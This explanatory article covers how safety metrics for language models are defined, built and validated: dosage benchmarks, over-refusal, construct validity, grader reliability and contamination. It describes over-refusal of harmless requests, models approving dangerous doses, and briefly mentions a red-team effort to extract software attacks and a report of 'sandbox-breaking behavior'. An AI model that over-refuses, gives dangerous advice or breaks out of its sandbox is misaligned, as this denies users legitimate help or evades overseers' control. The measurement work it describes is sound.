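# Building and validating safety metrics alongside capability benchmarks for language models

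## What safety metrics and capability benchmarks each measure

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, that measures what a language model can do at its best. A safety metric, such as the share of dangerous requests a model complies with, measures how often or how badly the model behaves harmfully under stated conditions. Developers test each new model before release, publish both kinds of score, and use both when deciding whether to release it. Some governments and outside research groups also test models before release.

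Safety researchers adopted their test format from capability testing, where computer scientists had long run every system on the same test set and ranked the systems by a single score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and concluded that this format is rather poorly suited to measuring safety. Much of the trouble is that safety and capability scores can both appear as percentages but need to be interpreted quite differently.

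### A question about painkillers

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces DoseBench, a benchmark of 230 questions about whether someone who has taken paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) or ibuprofen can take more. Most of the questions come from Reddit. Two annotators labelled each question against US product labels, marking the proposed dose as permitted in 74 cases, prohibited in 114 and ambiguous in 42. The ambiguous cases usually lacked essential information, such as the time of the last dose. Eight models answered each question five times, and the researchers took each model's most common answer to a question as its final one.

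In one of the Reddit questions, the proposed dose was 2,000 mg twice a day. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini approved it after checking only that the total stayed within the 4,000 mg daily maximum, but each dose is double the 1,000 mg single-dose limit.

The table gives some of the results, in percent. Accuracy is the share of all 230 questions on which the final answer matched the label.

| Model or rule | Accuracy | Prohibited doses approved | Ambiguous questions recognised |
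|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0 | 14.0 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3 | 48.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2 | 22.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with a checklist in the prompt | 30.9 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with label facts in the prompt | 65.7 | 28.9 | 33.3 |
| Always answering "no" | 49.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first two models are practically tied on accuracy, and a buyer who looked only at that column would pick GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini approved 55 of the 114 prohibited doses, while Qwen2.5-14B approved 16. Accuracy and safety therefore rank the two models differently on the same 230 items.

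The bottom row shows the opposite mistake. A program that always answers "no" never approves a dangerous dose, but it also rejects every safe one. GPT-5.4-mini moved toward this behavior when the researchers added a checklist reminding it to look at timing, totals and missing information. Its false approvals fell to zero, but its accuracy dropped below the 32.2% that a program would get by always answering "yes".

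To be safe, a chatbot must also answer safely every time, which is harder to see in the table. GPT-5.6-terra, the most consistent of the eight models, repeated its most common answer in 93.6% of runs but was right on only 54.8% of questions, so consistency does not guarantee correctness. If a model rejects a prohibited dose in three runs and approves it in two, the majority rule counts its answer as safe, although about two in five people asking would get the dangerous answer.

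The safety of a response can also depend on who is asking. DoseBench covers label rules for healthy adults and deliberately leaves out children, prescription drugs and chronic disease. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much a user's circumstances matter in *Safe for Whom?*. They collected health and finance advice from three leading models and had another language model rate the safety of each response on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for a user with a detailed profile. For highly vulnerable users, ratings of the same responses fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The researchers did not validate their judge against human experts at scale, and they warn against taking the two-point drop literally, but ratings fell for all three models in both subjects.

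*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A judge model that read each response with only the last few turns rated 21% to 26% of conversations high-risk, depending on the country. When the judge also saw what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, that share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations that had looked safe were rated unsafe for that user. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, because advice that is harmless for most people can be dangerous for someone with a surgical history. The conversations are real, but the risk ratings come from a language model. No clinician scored the answers, and what the users did next is unknown.

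Similar gaps appear when researchers score accuracy and safety separately. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces* tested five chatbots on patient questions about shingles. All five had the same median accuracy score, 4.00, but a majority of raters judged 66 of the 230 answers potentially unsafe. Standard medical benchmarks would miss these safety problems. *RxSafeBench* (2025), which uses simulated consultations, points out that exam-style question sets mostly cover general medical knowledge and leave out the drug interactions and contraindications that matter for a particular patient.

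### From phenomenon to claim

Turning a worry about unsafe medical advice into a figure such as 14.0% takes a series of choices. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, describes these choices as a chain. The chain starts with a phenomenon, the abstract quality of interest. A task stands in for the phenomenon, a metric turns the model's responses into a score, and the score supports a claim. In the paper's example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. The claim would then be that a model with a high score reasons well about mathematics.

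The chain can break at any link, starting with the first, where the phenomenon may have no agreed meaning. Most benchmarks in the review defined the phenomenon they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. Kousar and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a safe answer narrowly, as one that agrees with the US adult labels for two drugs. That definition is clear, but it doesn't cover other drugs.

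Tasks are another weak point, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. DoseBench starts from real questions but requires models to reply with a one- or two-sentence explanation and one of three letters. A chatbot in ordinary use writes several paragraphs, and a warning in the last one might make up for a bad answer or go unread.

Scores are misleading when they combine different kinds of error, as accuracy does by counting a needless refusal the same as a dangerous approval. They are also misleading when reported without their uncertainty, and only 16% of the reviewed benchmarks included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

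Claims usually fail because they go beyond the evidence. DoseBench supports the claim that GPT-5.4-mini approved none of 114 prohibited doses with this checklist in its prompt, but not the claim that the model is safe for medication advice. OpenAI made a similar correction six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), when it expanded the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) to clarify that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

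Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about the quality it is named after. The idea comes from psychology, where testers needed to measure traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Researchers assess it through several narrower kinds of validity. A test has content validity when its items cover all the important parts of the quality. It has convergent validity when its score agrees with other tests of the same quality, and discriminant validity when its score is independent of tests that measure something else. A "safety" score that merely rises with general ability lacks discriminant validity. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts behaviour outside the test, which for a chatbot means behaviour in real use. A test has ecological validity when its conditions resemble those in which people use the model. Only 53.4% of the articles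 that Bean and colleagues reviewed presented any evidence of construct validity.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's propensity, or what it tends to do, can differ from its capability, or what it can do. For example, a model may be able to work out that it is too early for another dose of medication, but still tend to answer before it knows when the last dose was.

DoseBench shows that a model can improve in accuracy while getting worse on safety metrics. When Kousar and colleagues put the label facts into the prompt, all eight models became more accurate, but six became worse at recognising that a question lacked necessary information. GPT-5.4-mini is the clearest case in the table, since it got more questions right but also approved more prohibited doses. The most likely explanation is that the facts helped the models apply the rules but also made them more likely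 to give a definite answer.

More of a capability helps, or at least does no harm, on any task that needs it. A propensity can be too weak or too strong. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, speak of an "ideal band" and illustrate it with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. An overcautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500; both lose, though both may be able to do the sum. (The researchers also turn the idea into a statistical model, in which an ordinary capability is the special case of a band without an upper limit.)

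A model can fail a safety test by giving harmful help or by over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it looks harmful. Anthropic, which makes Claude, measures both. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with stricter and looser safeguards, reports results on harmful and benign requests from the same 16 policy areas, in seven languages. Without any product instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the benign ones. On claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own instructions to every conversation, the figures were 99.53% and 0.34%, so harmful responses fell about elevenfold, from 5.33% to 0.47%. The increase in over-refusal is not always so small. In coding-agent tests, Anthropic found that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, refused malicious requests much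 more reliably than the version before it but also over-refused more.

The Fable figures also show that a model's safety depends on the product around it, since the underlying model was the same in both settings and only the product changed. Anthropic adds that its grading is strict, and that many of the responses it counted as harmful discouraged drug use but included procedural detail.

Capability tests aim to measure the most a model can do. A model that succeeds once, with the right prompt and tools, has the capability, and a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Underestimating a model matters most when the capability is itself dangerous, such as helping someone make biological weapons. For several tests of dangerous capabilities, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse, because refusals were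 lowering the scores.

Safety testers usually want a rate, because they need to know how often something bad happens across many ordinary requests. Sometimes the worst case matters more. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working software attacks out of Fable 5.1. It obtained none from that model alone, but an average over those requests would have meant very little, because finding a single general method for defeating the safeguards would have mattered far more. Rates also usually count every failure alike, so approving a tablet half an hour early counts the same as approving a fatal overdose. According to Yu and colleagues, 79% of 210 safety benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on pass–fail proportions, and only 36 distinguish degrees of severity.

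Safety may not improve along with capability. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 is far more competent than GPT-2 and could therefore help with weapon designs that GPT-2 could not produce. Fable 5.1 beat its predecessor, Fable 5, on most of Anthropic's capability tests but did worse on harmful requests without product instructions (94.67% against 96.94%). Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk health conversations rose with each model generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. This last result is weaker than it looks because people may have brought harder questions to the newer models, but it does not support the idea that safety improves with capability.

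### Who runs the tests, and when

Developers run most of these tests, first on intermediate versions during training and then on the version they intend to release. Outsiders usually get access shortly before release. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), three outside organizations tested the model behind Anthropic's November release: the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two independent groups, METR and Frontier Design. Academics mostly study models that the public already uses, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did.

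The main public record of a model's capability and safety tests is the system card, which the developer publishes with the model. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas: catastrophic risk thresholds, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment, the model's welfare, and capabilities. It also records which configuration each test used, and the harmlessness figures above can't be interpreted without that information. Anthropic separately publishes periodic risk reports on all its models together. Cards can change after release, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists several addenda and updates to the GPT-6 cards. Outside testing matters even when the developer's own work is careful, because the developer writes the card, chooses most of the tests and has a product to sell.

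A tester who wants a safety score to inform a release decision must first define the harm and the exact claim the score will have to support. The tester then writes the test items, checks the grader (the person, rule or language model that labels each response), and works out how many items and repeated runs the claim requires. Capability tests run alongside, because the tester needs both sets of results to examine whether the safety scores measure anything distinct from ability. Long conversations and users' trust need their own tests, since single questions miss them. The tester can then forecast how the model will behave after release, compare the forecast with what happens, and look for scores that have stopped tracking behaviour. The release decision draws on all of these steps, as does any judgement of how much the scores can support.

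## Defining the harm and the claim before writing any test

The writer of a grade-school math benchmark can assume that everyone agrees on the right answers, but there is no such answer key for replies to someone who hints at suicide. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of the people who build safety benchmarks, points out that the qualities those benchmarks measure depend on values and context. The tester therefore has to write down what counts as a bad answer, and for whom, before scoring any replies.

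Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many studies of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model past its safeguards) skip this step. Researchers often go straight from the vague word "safety" to a set of prompts, a grader and a success rate. They give the example of a researcher who defines a violation as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A grader could apply that rule perfectly, and the score would still be worthless as a measure of safety. More test items and better graders reduce measurement error, but they can't fix a bad definition.

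*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes draft guidance that also has evaluators define their objectives (Practice 1.1) before they choose benchmarks (Practice 1.2). The draft mainly concerns capabilities, however, and Princeton researchers who commented on it urged NIST to widen its scope.

### From a worry to a written definition

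"Harmful mental health advice" is too vague to test until the tester says what the harm is, who suffers it and in what setting. Yu and colleagues limited their small demonstration benchmark on mental health to teenagers in the United States, because the risks differ by age and region. They could then use a national survey of US high-school students to estimate how common each problem is. Testers who set no limit usually end up with a narrow scope anyway. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that the definitions of harm in 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents were overwhelmingly Western and English-centric.

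The next step is to describe both a violation and a good response, because a reply can avoid every violation and still be useless. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) uses a codebook with five elements of an adequate reply, including naming the danger explicitly (a helpline number alone does not count), showing concern and encouraging the user to reach out to someone. VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test that *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) examines, rates replies as best practice, suboptimal or high potential for harm. The middle level lets raters separate out replies that do no obvious damage but miss the hint. If they could choose only "safe" or "unsafe", they would have to group those replies with the best or the worst.

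Most harms also have parts, and the tester should score them separately. HELM Safety, a widely used test suite, averages five benchmarks into one number. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) argues that nobody can sensibly check whether such an average is valid, though a researcher can check a component dataset that might measure a single quality. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) applies seven criteria to replies to users who show signs of psychosis, including whether the reply validates a delusion, embellishes it, challenges it or fails to refer the user to help. Each part needs enough test items of its own.

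Testers also have to decide how much each level of severity counts. Yu and colleagues took four levels of need from a clinical assessment for young people and, with experts' help, gave them weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose two models each answer 100 teenagers. Model A mishandles eight cases at the second-lowest level, and Model B mishandles one at the top level. B looks safer if the tester only counts failures. With the weights, A scores 0.8 and B scores 1.0, so A looks safer. If the tester had spaced the levels evenly, at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, A would score 2.7 and B would look safer again. Because the weights can change which model looks safer, they need a justification that does not depend on the results.

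Evaluators often consider severity only after a bad result. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that one of the new models did significantly worse than GPT-4o on sexual and exploitative content. The company's researchers then reviewed the outputs by hand and described the violations as low severity. They may well have been right, but readers can't check that judgement because the metric didn't measure severity.

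A list of exclusions should follow. Kousar and colleagues, for example, left children and prescription drugs out of their painkiller questions. The claim that the score should support comes last. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends stating the intended interpretation, the population, the test procedure and the decision that the score will inform. Leaving any of these out makes unfair comparisons easy. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a drug trial that sets three-year survival on the old treatment against two-year survival on the new one, a flaw that no sample size would fix.

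### How often benchmark authors do this

Two large reviews suggest that many benchmark authors leave out some of these steps. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences for language model benchmarks. Keyword matching left 2,189 papers, screening with GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. Of the 445, 78.2% defined the quality they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that researchers widely accept. The quality had several parts in 61.2% of the benchmarks.

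These figures describe what authors wrote, so a paper could count among the 53.4% that offered evidence of construct validity even if that evidence was weak. They also say little about safety in particular, since only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment. The review leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, which covers most of what appears in system cards. One main reviewer judged most of the papers. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, their agreement had a kappa of 0.524. (Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree.)

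Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks from conferences and preprints. They found that 170 (81%) covered only known risks defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. Another 33 searched for new forms of risks that researchers already expected, and seven went further. Most relied on pass–fail rates. Of the 36 that distinguished degrees of severity, 14 gave a principled reason for their scale. Only 72 (34%) specified the risks they left uncovered. Similarly, the review of agent benchmarks found that two of 40 weighted failures by severity.

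Yu and colleagues call their counts "indicative trends", and their sampling method supports that caution. They added benchmarks until new ones stopped revealing new patterns, at about 160, then continued to 210 as a check. This method works well for finding every kind of flaw but gives poor estimates of how common each one is. The review also cannot show that a benchmark with a justified severity scale predicts real harm any better than one without.

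The 81% figure suggests a limit of the procedure. Testers can't define a harm in advance if nobody has thought of it, so open-ended probing has to continue alongside the written tests.

### OpenAI's metrics for sensitive conversations

OpenAI went through most of these steps in public in October 2025, after updating the default model in ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step process. The company maps the possible harms, then begins to measure them using tests, real conversations and user research. Outside experts review its definitions and policies. OpenAI then changes the model and the product, and measures again.

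OpenAI sets out its definitions in what it calls taxonomies, detailed guides to the signs of a sensitive conversation and to good and bad replies. The first of three areas is psychosis and mania, where the model should respond with empathy but avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs. The second is self-harm and suicide. The third is emotional reliance, where the taxonomy separates healthy use from signs of an exclusive attachment that damages users' relationships or well-being or interferes with their obligations. OpenAI left severe depression out of the first area because its work on suicide already dealt with the most acute cases.

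Of the more than 170 clinicians who took part, some wrote ideal replies, some rated replies and others gave general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies, comparing the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. Separately, an automated grader scored the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 conversations in each area.

| Area | August GPT-5, automated score | October GPT-5, automated score | Clinicians' count of undesired replies, October GPT-5 against GPT-4o |
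|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 39% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% fewer |

The last column has a different baseline from the others, so the table does not show that clinicians saw less improvement than the grader did. OpenAI also deliberately built the test conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, which lowers the August scores. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

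OpenAI defines the 92% in two different ways. In the blog post, it is the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's desired behaviour. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, the matching score is 0.926, the share of replies without output that OpenAI's policy disallows. These claims differ because a cold, generic reply may contain nothing disallowed and still fall well short of desired behaviour. The self-harm figures do not match at all. The blog post gives 77%, while the addendum gives the August model 0.874 for requests that show intent and 0.805 for requests for instructions. No average of those two scores is as low as 77%, so OpenAI must have used a different test or a stricter rule for the blog post.

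A careful, narrower claim would be that OpenAI's grader found no breach of OpenAI's policy in about 92% of the updated model's replies across more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving possible psychosis or mania.

Even that claim soon went out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published 16 days later, gives the same August model a score of 0.688 on emotional reliance instead of 0.507. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve, but it does not explain the change. A reader who compared one model's October score with another's November score would be comparing results from two different tests.

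The same card shows why a safety claim should specify its setting. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly lower than its predecessor on hard conversations about emotional reliance (0.785 against 0.812). It did better in early measurements on live traffic, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that improvement. Which model is safer depends on whether the claim is about hard conversations or ordinary ones.

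### What expert disagreement does to a high score

OpenAI's clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. If two clinicians judge the same replies and agree on a share *p* of them, they can both accept at most that share, and only one of them accepts each of the rest. Their average acceptance rate therefore cannot exceed (1 + *p*)/2, which is 85.5% when *p* is 0.71 and 88.5% when *p* is 0.77.

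The automated scores of 91%, 92% and 97% are all above that limit. Either clinicians would agree more often about the new model's replies than they did in OpenAI's review, or the grader accepts replies that some clinicians would reject. The first explanation is plausible, because the clinicians' sample included replies from an older model and it is easier to agree about replies that are clearly good. But OpenAI has not published the agreement rate for the new model alone. Until someone measures it, a move from 92% to 97% means the model fits OpenAI's written policy better, but is weak evidence of better care.

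Percentage agreement can also overstate how reliable raters are. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model's harm labels matched those of mental health experts in 78% to 87% of cases, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when most replies get the same label.

Averaging more experts helps only if their disagreements are random. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies on eight scales after a 90-minute training session. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40, and disagreement was greater for suicide and self-harm than for attention deficit disorder. The psychiatrists had different standards. One mainly asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the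 person close the chat. The third wanted the model to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5 for boundaries. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4 on that scale, the third almost always gave a 2, and averaging those scores gives a 3 that reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

Three psychiatrists can't show how common such splits are, and other studies have found much better agreement. In the five-element codebook, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.82. On VERA-MH, reliability between clinicians was about 0.77. Both give raters more specific things to look for, such as whether the reply directs the user to a particular service. Narrower definitions probably make agreement easier, partly because they avoid the question of what a good reply should achieve, which divided the psychiatrists. A tester can reasonably use the narrow criteria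 for the main score and report scores on the contested ones separately for each school of thought.

### When the developer writes the definition

In OpenAI's tests, a violation means a breach of OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI still used that metric in its 2026 card for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The developer has good reasons to write the definition, since it knows the product and sees the conversations in which the model fails. But it can also raise its score by loosening the policy without changing the model, and an outsider who has only the score cannot tell whether the model improved or the policy loosened. Outside standards offer some protection, though Yu and colleagues found that only 79 of their 210 benchmarks (38%) based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

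In its blog post, OpenAI gives an example of what it considers a good model reply to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply states plainly that no aircraft can do this, suggests calming exercises, lists people to contact and invites the user to keep talking. The seven psychosis criteria include "Challenges", "Provides Non-Referral Advice" and "Continues Conversation". If these are faults, as "Stigmatizes" and "No Referral" on the same list clearly are, the reply has three of them.

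A second model that responded with only a calm sentence and a referral would rank above OpenAI's model on the seven criteria, but the psychiatrist who worried about people closing the chat might well rank it lower.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to GPT-4o and GPT-5. According to Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, it judged 43% of GPT-4o's replies harmful and 53% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's clinicians, however, ranked the two models in the opposite order.

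Part of the gap comes from timing, because the Center tested the GPT-5 that launched in August and the clinicians rated the October update. The prompts and definitions also differed. Futurism reported that GPT-4o refused to write a fictional suicide note to parents, while GPT-5 wrote one, and the Center counted that against GPT-5. OpenAI had by then moved its safety training away from refusing categories of request and toward judging whether the output itself is safe, so harmless fiction could pass. Finding out how much of the disagreement comes from the definitions would require scoring the same replies from both models under each definition.

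## Building the test items and checking the grader

After defining the harm, a tester needs test items and a grader to label the replies. Flaws in either can change a safety score by more than the difference between two models' scores.

### Where the items come from

Experts can write the items, or a language model can generate them. Testers can also take them from real conversations or from cases that earlier models got wrong. The source of the items determines which claim the test results can support.

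*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) used 576 prompts that specialist annotators wrote on five subjects, including self-harm and misinformation. Experts can deliberately cover rare and serious dangers, so their items support claims about how a model handles them. But the items can't show how often real users raise these dangers, and an expert may phrase a request more clearly than a frightened user would.

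Generated items are cheaper and can cover a wide range of situations. In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) used language models to produce 500 prompts about risks to children. A clinical psychologist reviewed the prompts in the clinical categories and rated 73% of them very realistic, and the researchers revised the set based on this review. Seven models failed on between 2% and 58% of the prompts, so the items separate models well. But the generating model may refuse to write some items, which leaves gaps. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to adapt violent requests to other countries. The model refused in several cases, and the researchers had to write the variations by hand. If testers overlook such refusals, they will lose the most dangerous items first.

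Real conversations have natural wording, but only a random sample of them supports claims about ordinary use. Testers often choose harder cases because dangerous conversations are scarce. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for models released that August, describes three sets of prompts for measuring factual errors: typical fact-heavy conversations, conversations that users had flagged for errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The company warns that none of the three gives the error rate in real users' conversations with a released model.

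OpenAI builds its main safety tests, like its tests of sensitive conversations, from cases that its existing models handled badly. Tests like these can show whether a new model has fixed old problems, but they can also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose a model fails at random on 10% of 1,000 prompts, and the tester keeps the 100 failures as a benchmark. If the tester runs the same model on those 100 prompts again, the model will fail only about 10 of them, so its score will rise from 0% to 90% even though it hasn't changed. Real failures are less random, so the effect is smaller. Rerunning the old model on the finished set removes the part of the effect that comes from luck. The old model's lasting weaknesses will still be over-represented unless the tester collects failures from several models.

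### Saturation and contamination

A test set saturates when nearly every model passes nearly every item. By August 2025, OpenAI's models scored close to perfect on its standard set of requests for disallowed content. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said it planned to stop publishing the set because the scores no longer showed small changes in safety. It replaced the set with the harder Production Benchmarks, which use longer conversations modelled on real ones.

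Items that every model passes don't help compare models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They dropped 1,685 items because every text-generating model gave the same answer, and safety items made up a large share of these. Harder sets can saturate too. In the August 2026 card, six models scored between 0.965 and 1.000 on OpenAI's newer hate items, but between 0.604 and 0.865 on gore. A saturated set is still worth running because a sudden fall in the score would reveal a serious problem, but it can't rank good models.

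A high score can also come from contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test items or close copies of them during training. The model may then refuse the published wording of a request but comply with a new wording. Land and Bikel found that agreeing with a benchmark's wrong answer keys can be a sign of contamination, since a model that knows the subject should disagree with them. One reward model, which scores replies during another model's training, agreed with the wrong keys 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. It may have seen the items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to that benchmark, and its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

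Many of the wrong answer keys came from older benchmarks, whose errors later authors copied along with the items. Testers who reuse items should therefore recheck the answer keys. They can also write a private set and compare a model's scores on it with its scores on the public set, since a large gap suggests contamination. However, outsiders can't inspect private items.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

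To detect over-refusal, a tester needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, "How do I get into my locked car?" can be paired with "How do I get into my neighbour's locked car?" Unrelated harmless requests, such as one for a pancake recipe, are too easy because even a crude keyword filter would let them through.

The grader must then apply a different rule to each half. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) includes the expected target for each item in the grader's prompt, which is a refusal for harmful requests and an answer for the harmless items in XSTest, a benchmark of over-refusal. The tester should report both rates, since safety training can improve one and worsen the other, as with Claude Sonnet 5. The tester should also report the share of pairs in which the model got both halves right, because a model that always refuses scores 100% on the harmful half and 0% on pairs.

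Some requests have no clear harmless version, because the words don't reveal the user's purpose. A person who asks for sample messages that a child abuser might send, "to train school staff", could be a teacher or an abuser. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tell their graders to ignore such explanations if the reply contains usable harmful content. Their benchmark doesn't measure over-refusal, so a high score on it needs to be reported with a score from a test that does.

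### Wordings and repeated runs

Users phrase the same request in many ways, and a model may refuse one version and answer another. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested five models with several forms of each harmful request, including Chinese and mixed-language versions, and concluded that a single wording hides much of the variation. Testers should include several wordings of each request and report the worst result as well as the average. Different wordings of one request are not independent items, however, because a model that fails one is more likely to fail the others.

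Models can also reply differently to the same prompt. If a model fails an item in 10% of runs, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, while ten runs will miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

Repeated runs also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and a tester counts an item as failed if the grader flags any of 100 attempts. If all 100 replies are harmless, the grader still has an 87% chance of flagging at least one. The tester should count flagged replies separately from flagged items and have people check the replies that decide whether an item fails.

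### Fixing the grader before checking it

An automated grader consists of a model and a prompt that tells it how to judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) showed how much the prompt matters. The study collected replies from six models to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used public benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded all the replies 12 times, using prompts that were worded differently but defined harm the same way.

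DeepSeek V3's harmful-reply rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the grader's prompt, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, but models in the middle often changed places. Results varied most on copyright requests, by 39.6 points, and did not change on harassment requests.

Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was most accurate. It does show that a tester should choose the grader's model, prompt and settings before checking the grader against people, and repeat the check after changing any of them. A tester who compared several prompts and kept the one that gave the lowest rate could make a model look safer without changing it.

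### Labelling a sample by hand

The tester next draws a sample of graded replies for people to label. A random sample wastes effort when flagged replies are rare. If the grader flags 3% of replies, a random sample of 200 will contain only about six flagged ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead used a stratified sample of 100 replies that GPT-4o-mini had labelled unsafe and 100 that it had labelled safe. Two researchers labelled all 200 without seeing the grader's verdicts or which model had written each reply, then settled their disagreements. The grader matched the final labels on 93% of replies, and its errors tended to understate harm.

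A stratified sample has a different mix of replies from the full set, so the tester must reweight the results to match the full set. Suppose the grader flags 3% of replies and people judge a third of those harmful. The grader has then caught harm in about 1% of all replies. If people check 100 unflagged replies and find none harmful, the estimated share of harm caught is 100%. If they find one, it represents 1% of the unflagged 97%, or about another 1% of all replies, and the estimate falls to about 51%.

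The solution is to label many more of the unflagged replies that are likely to be harmful. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) split one pool into refusals (94.5%) and replies with some substance (5.5%), then weighted each group by its share. Testers can also oversample replies that a second grader flagged, or replies to the most dangerous requests. The sample should cover every category and model, since a grader may do well on one and badly on another.

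At least two people should label each reply independently. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) compared grades from 37 models with human labels on 534 entries and found that the best graders matched the labels closely. But only one person labelled each entry, so we can't tell from the study how often a second person would have agreed. In *CAREBench*, two parents agreed on 78% of replies, with a kappa of 0.525, and OpenAI's clinicians agreed on 71% to 77%.

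When human raters often disagree, some of a grader's apparent errors may be the raters' mistakes. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) compared an automated grader with 27 clinicians on 488 ratings. The correlation between a clinician and the grader was 0.49, higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians. Averaging several people's ratings or taking a majority vote can give a more reliable reference. For VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test, three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and all three agreed on about 75% of the ratings. According to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the grader's reliability against the clinicians' majority was 0.81 on a scale similar to kappa. The clinicians had trained together on the scoring guide and worked for the company that ran the study, so outside clinicians might agree less.

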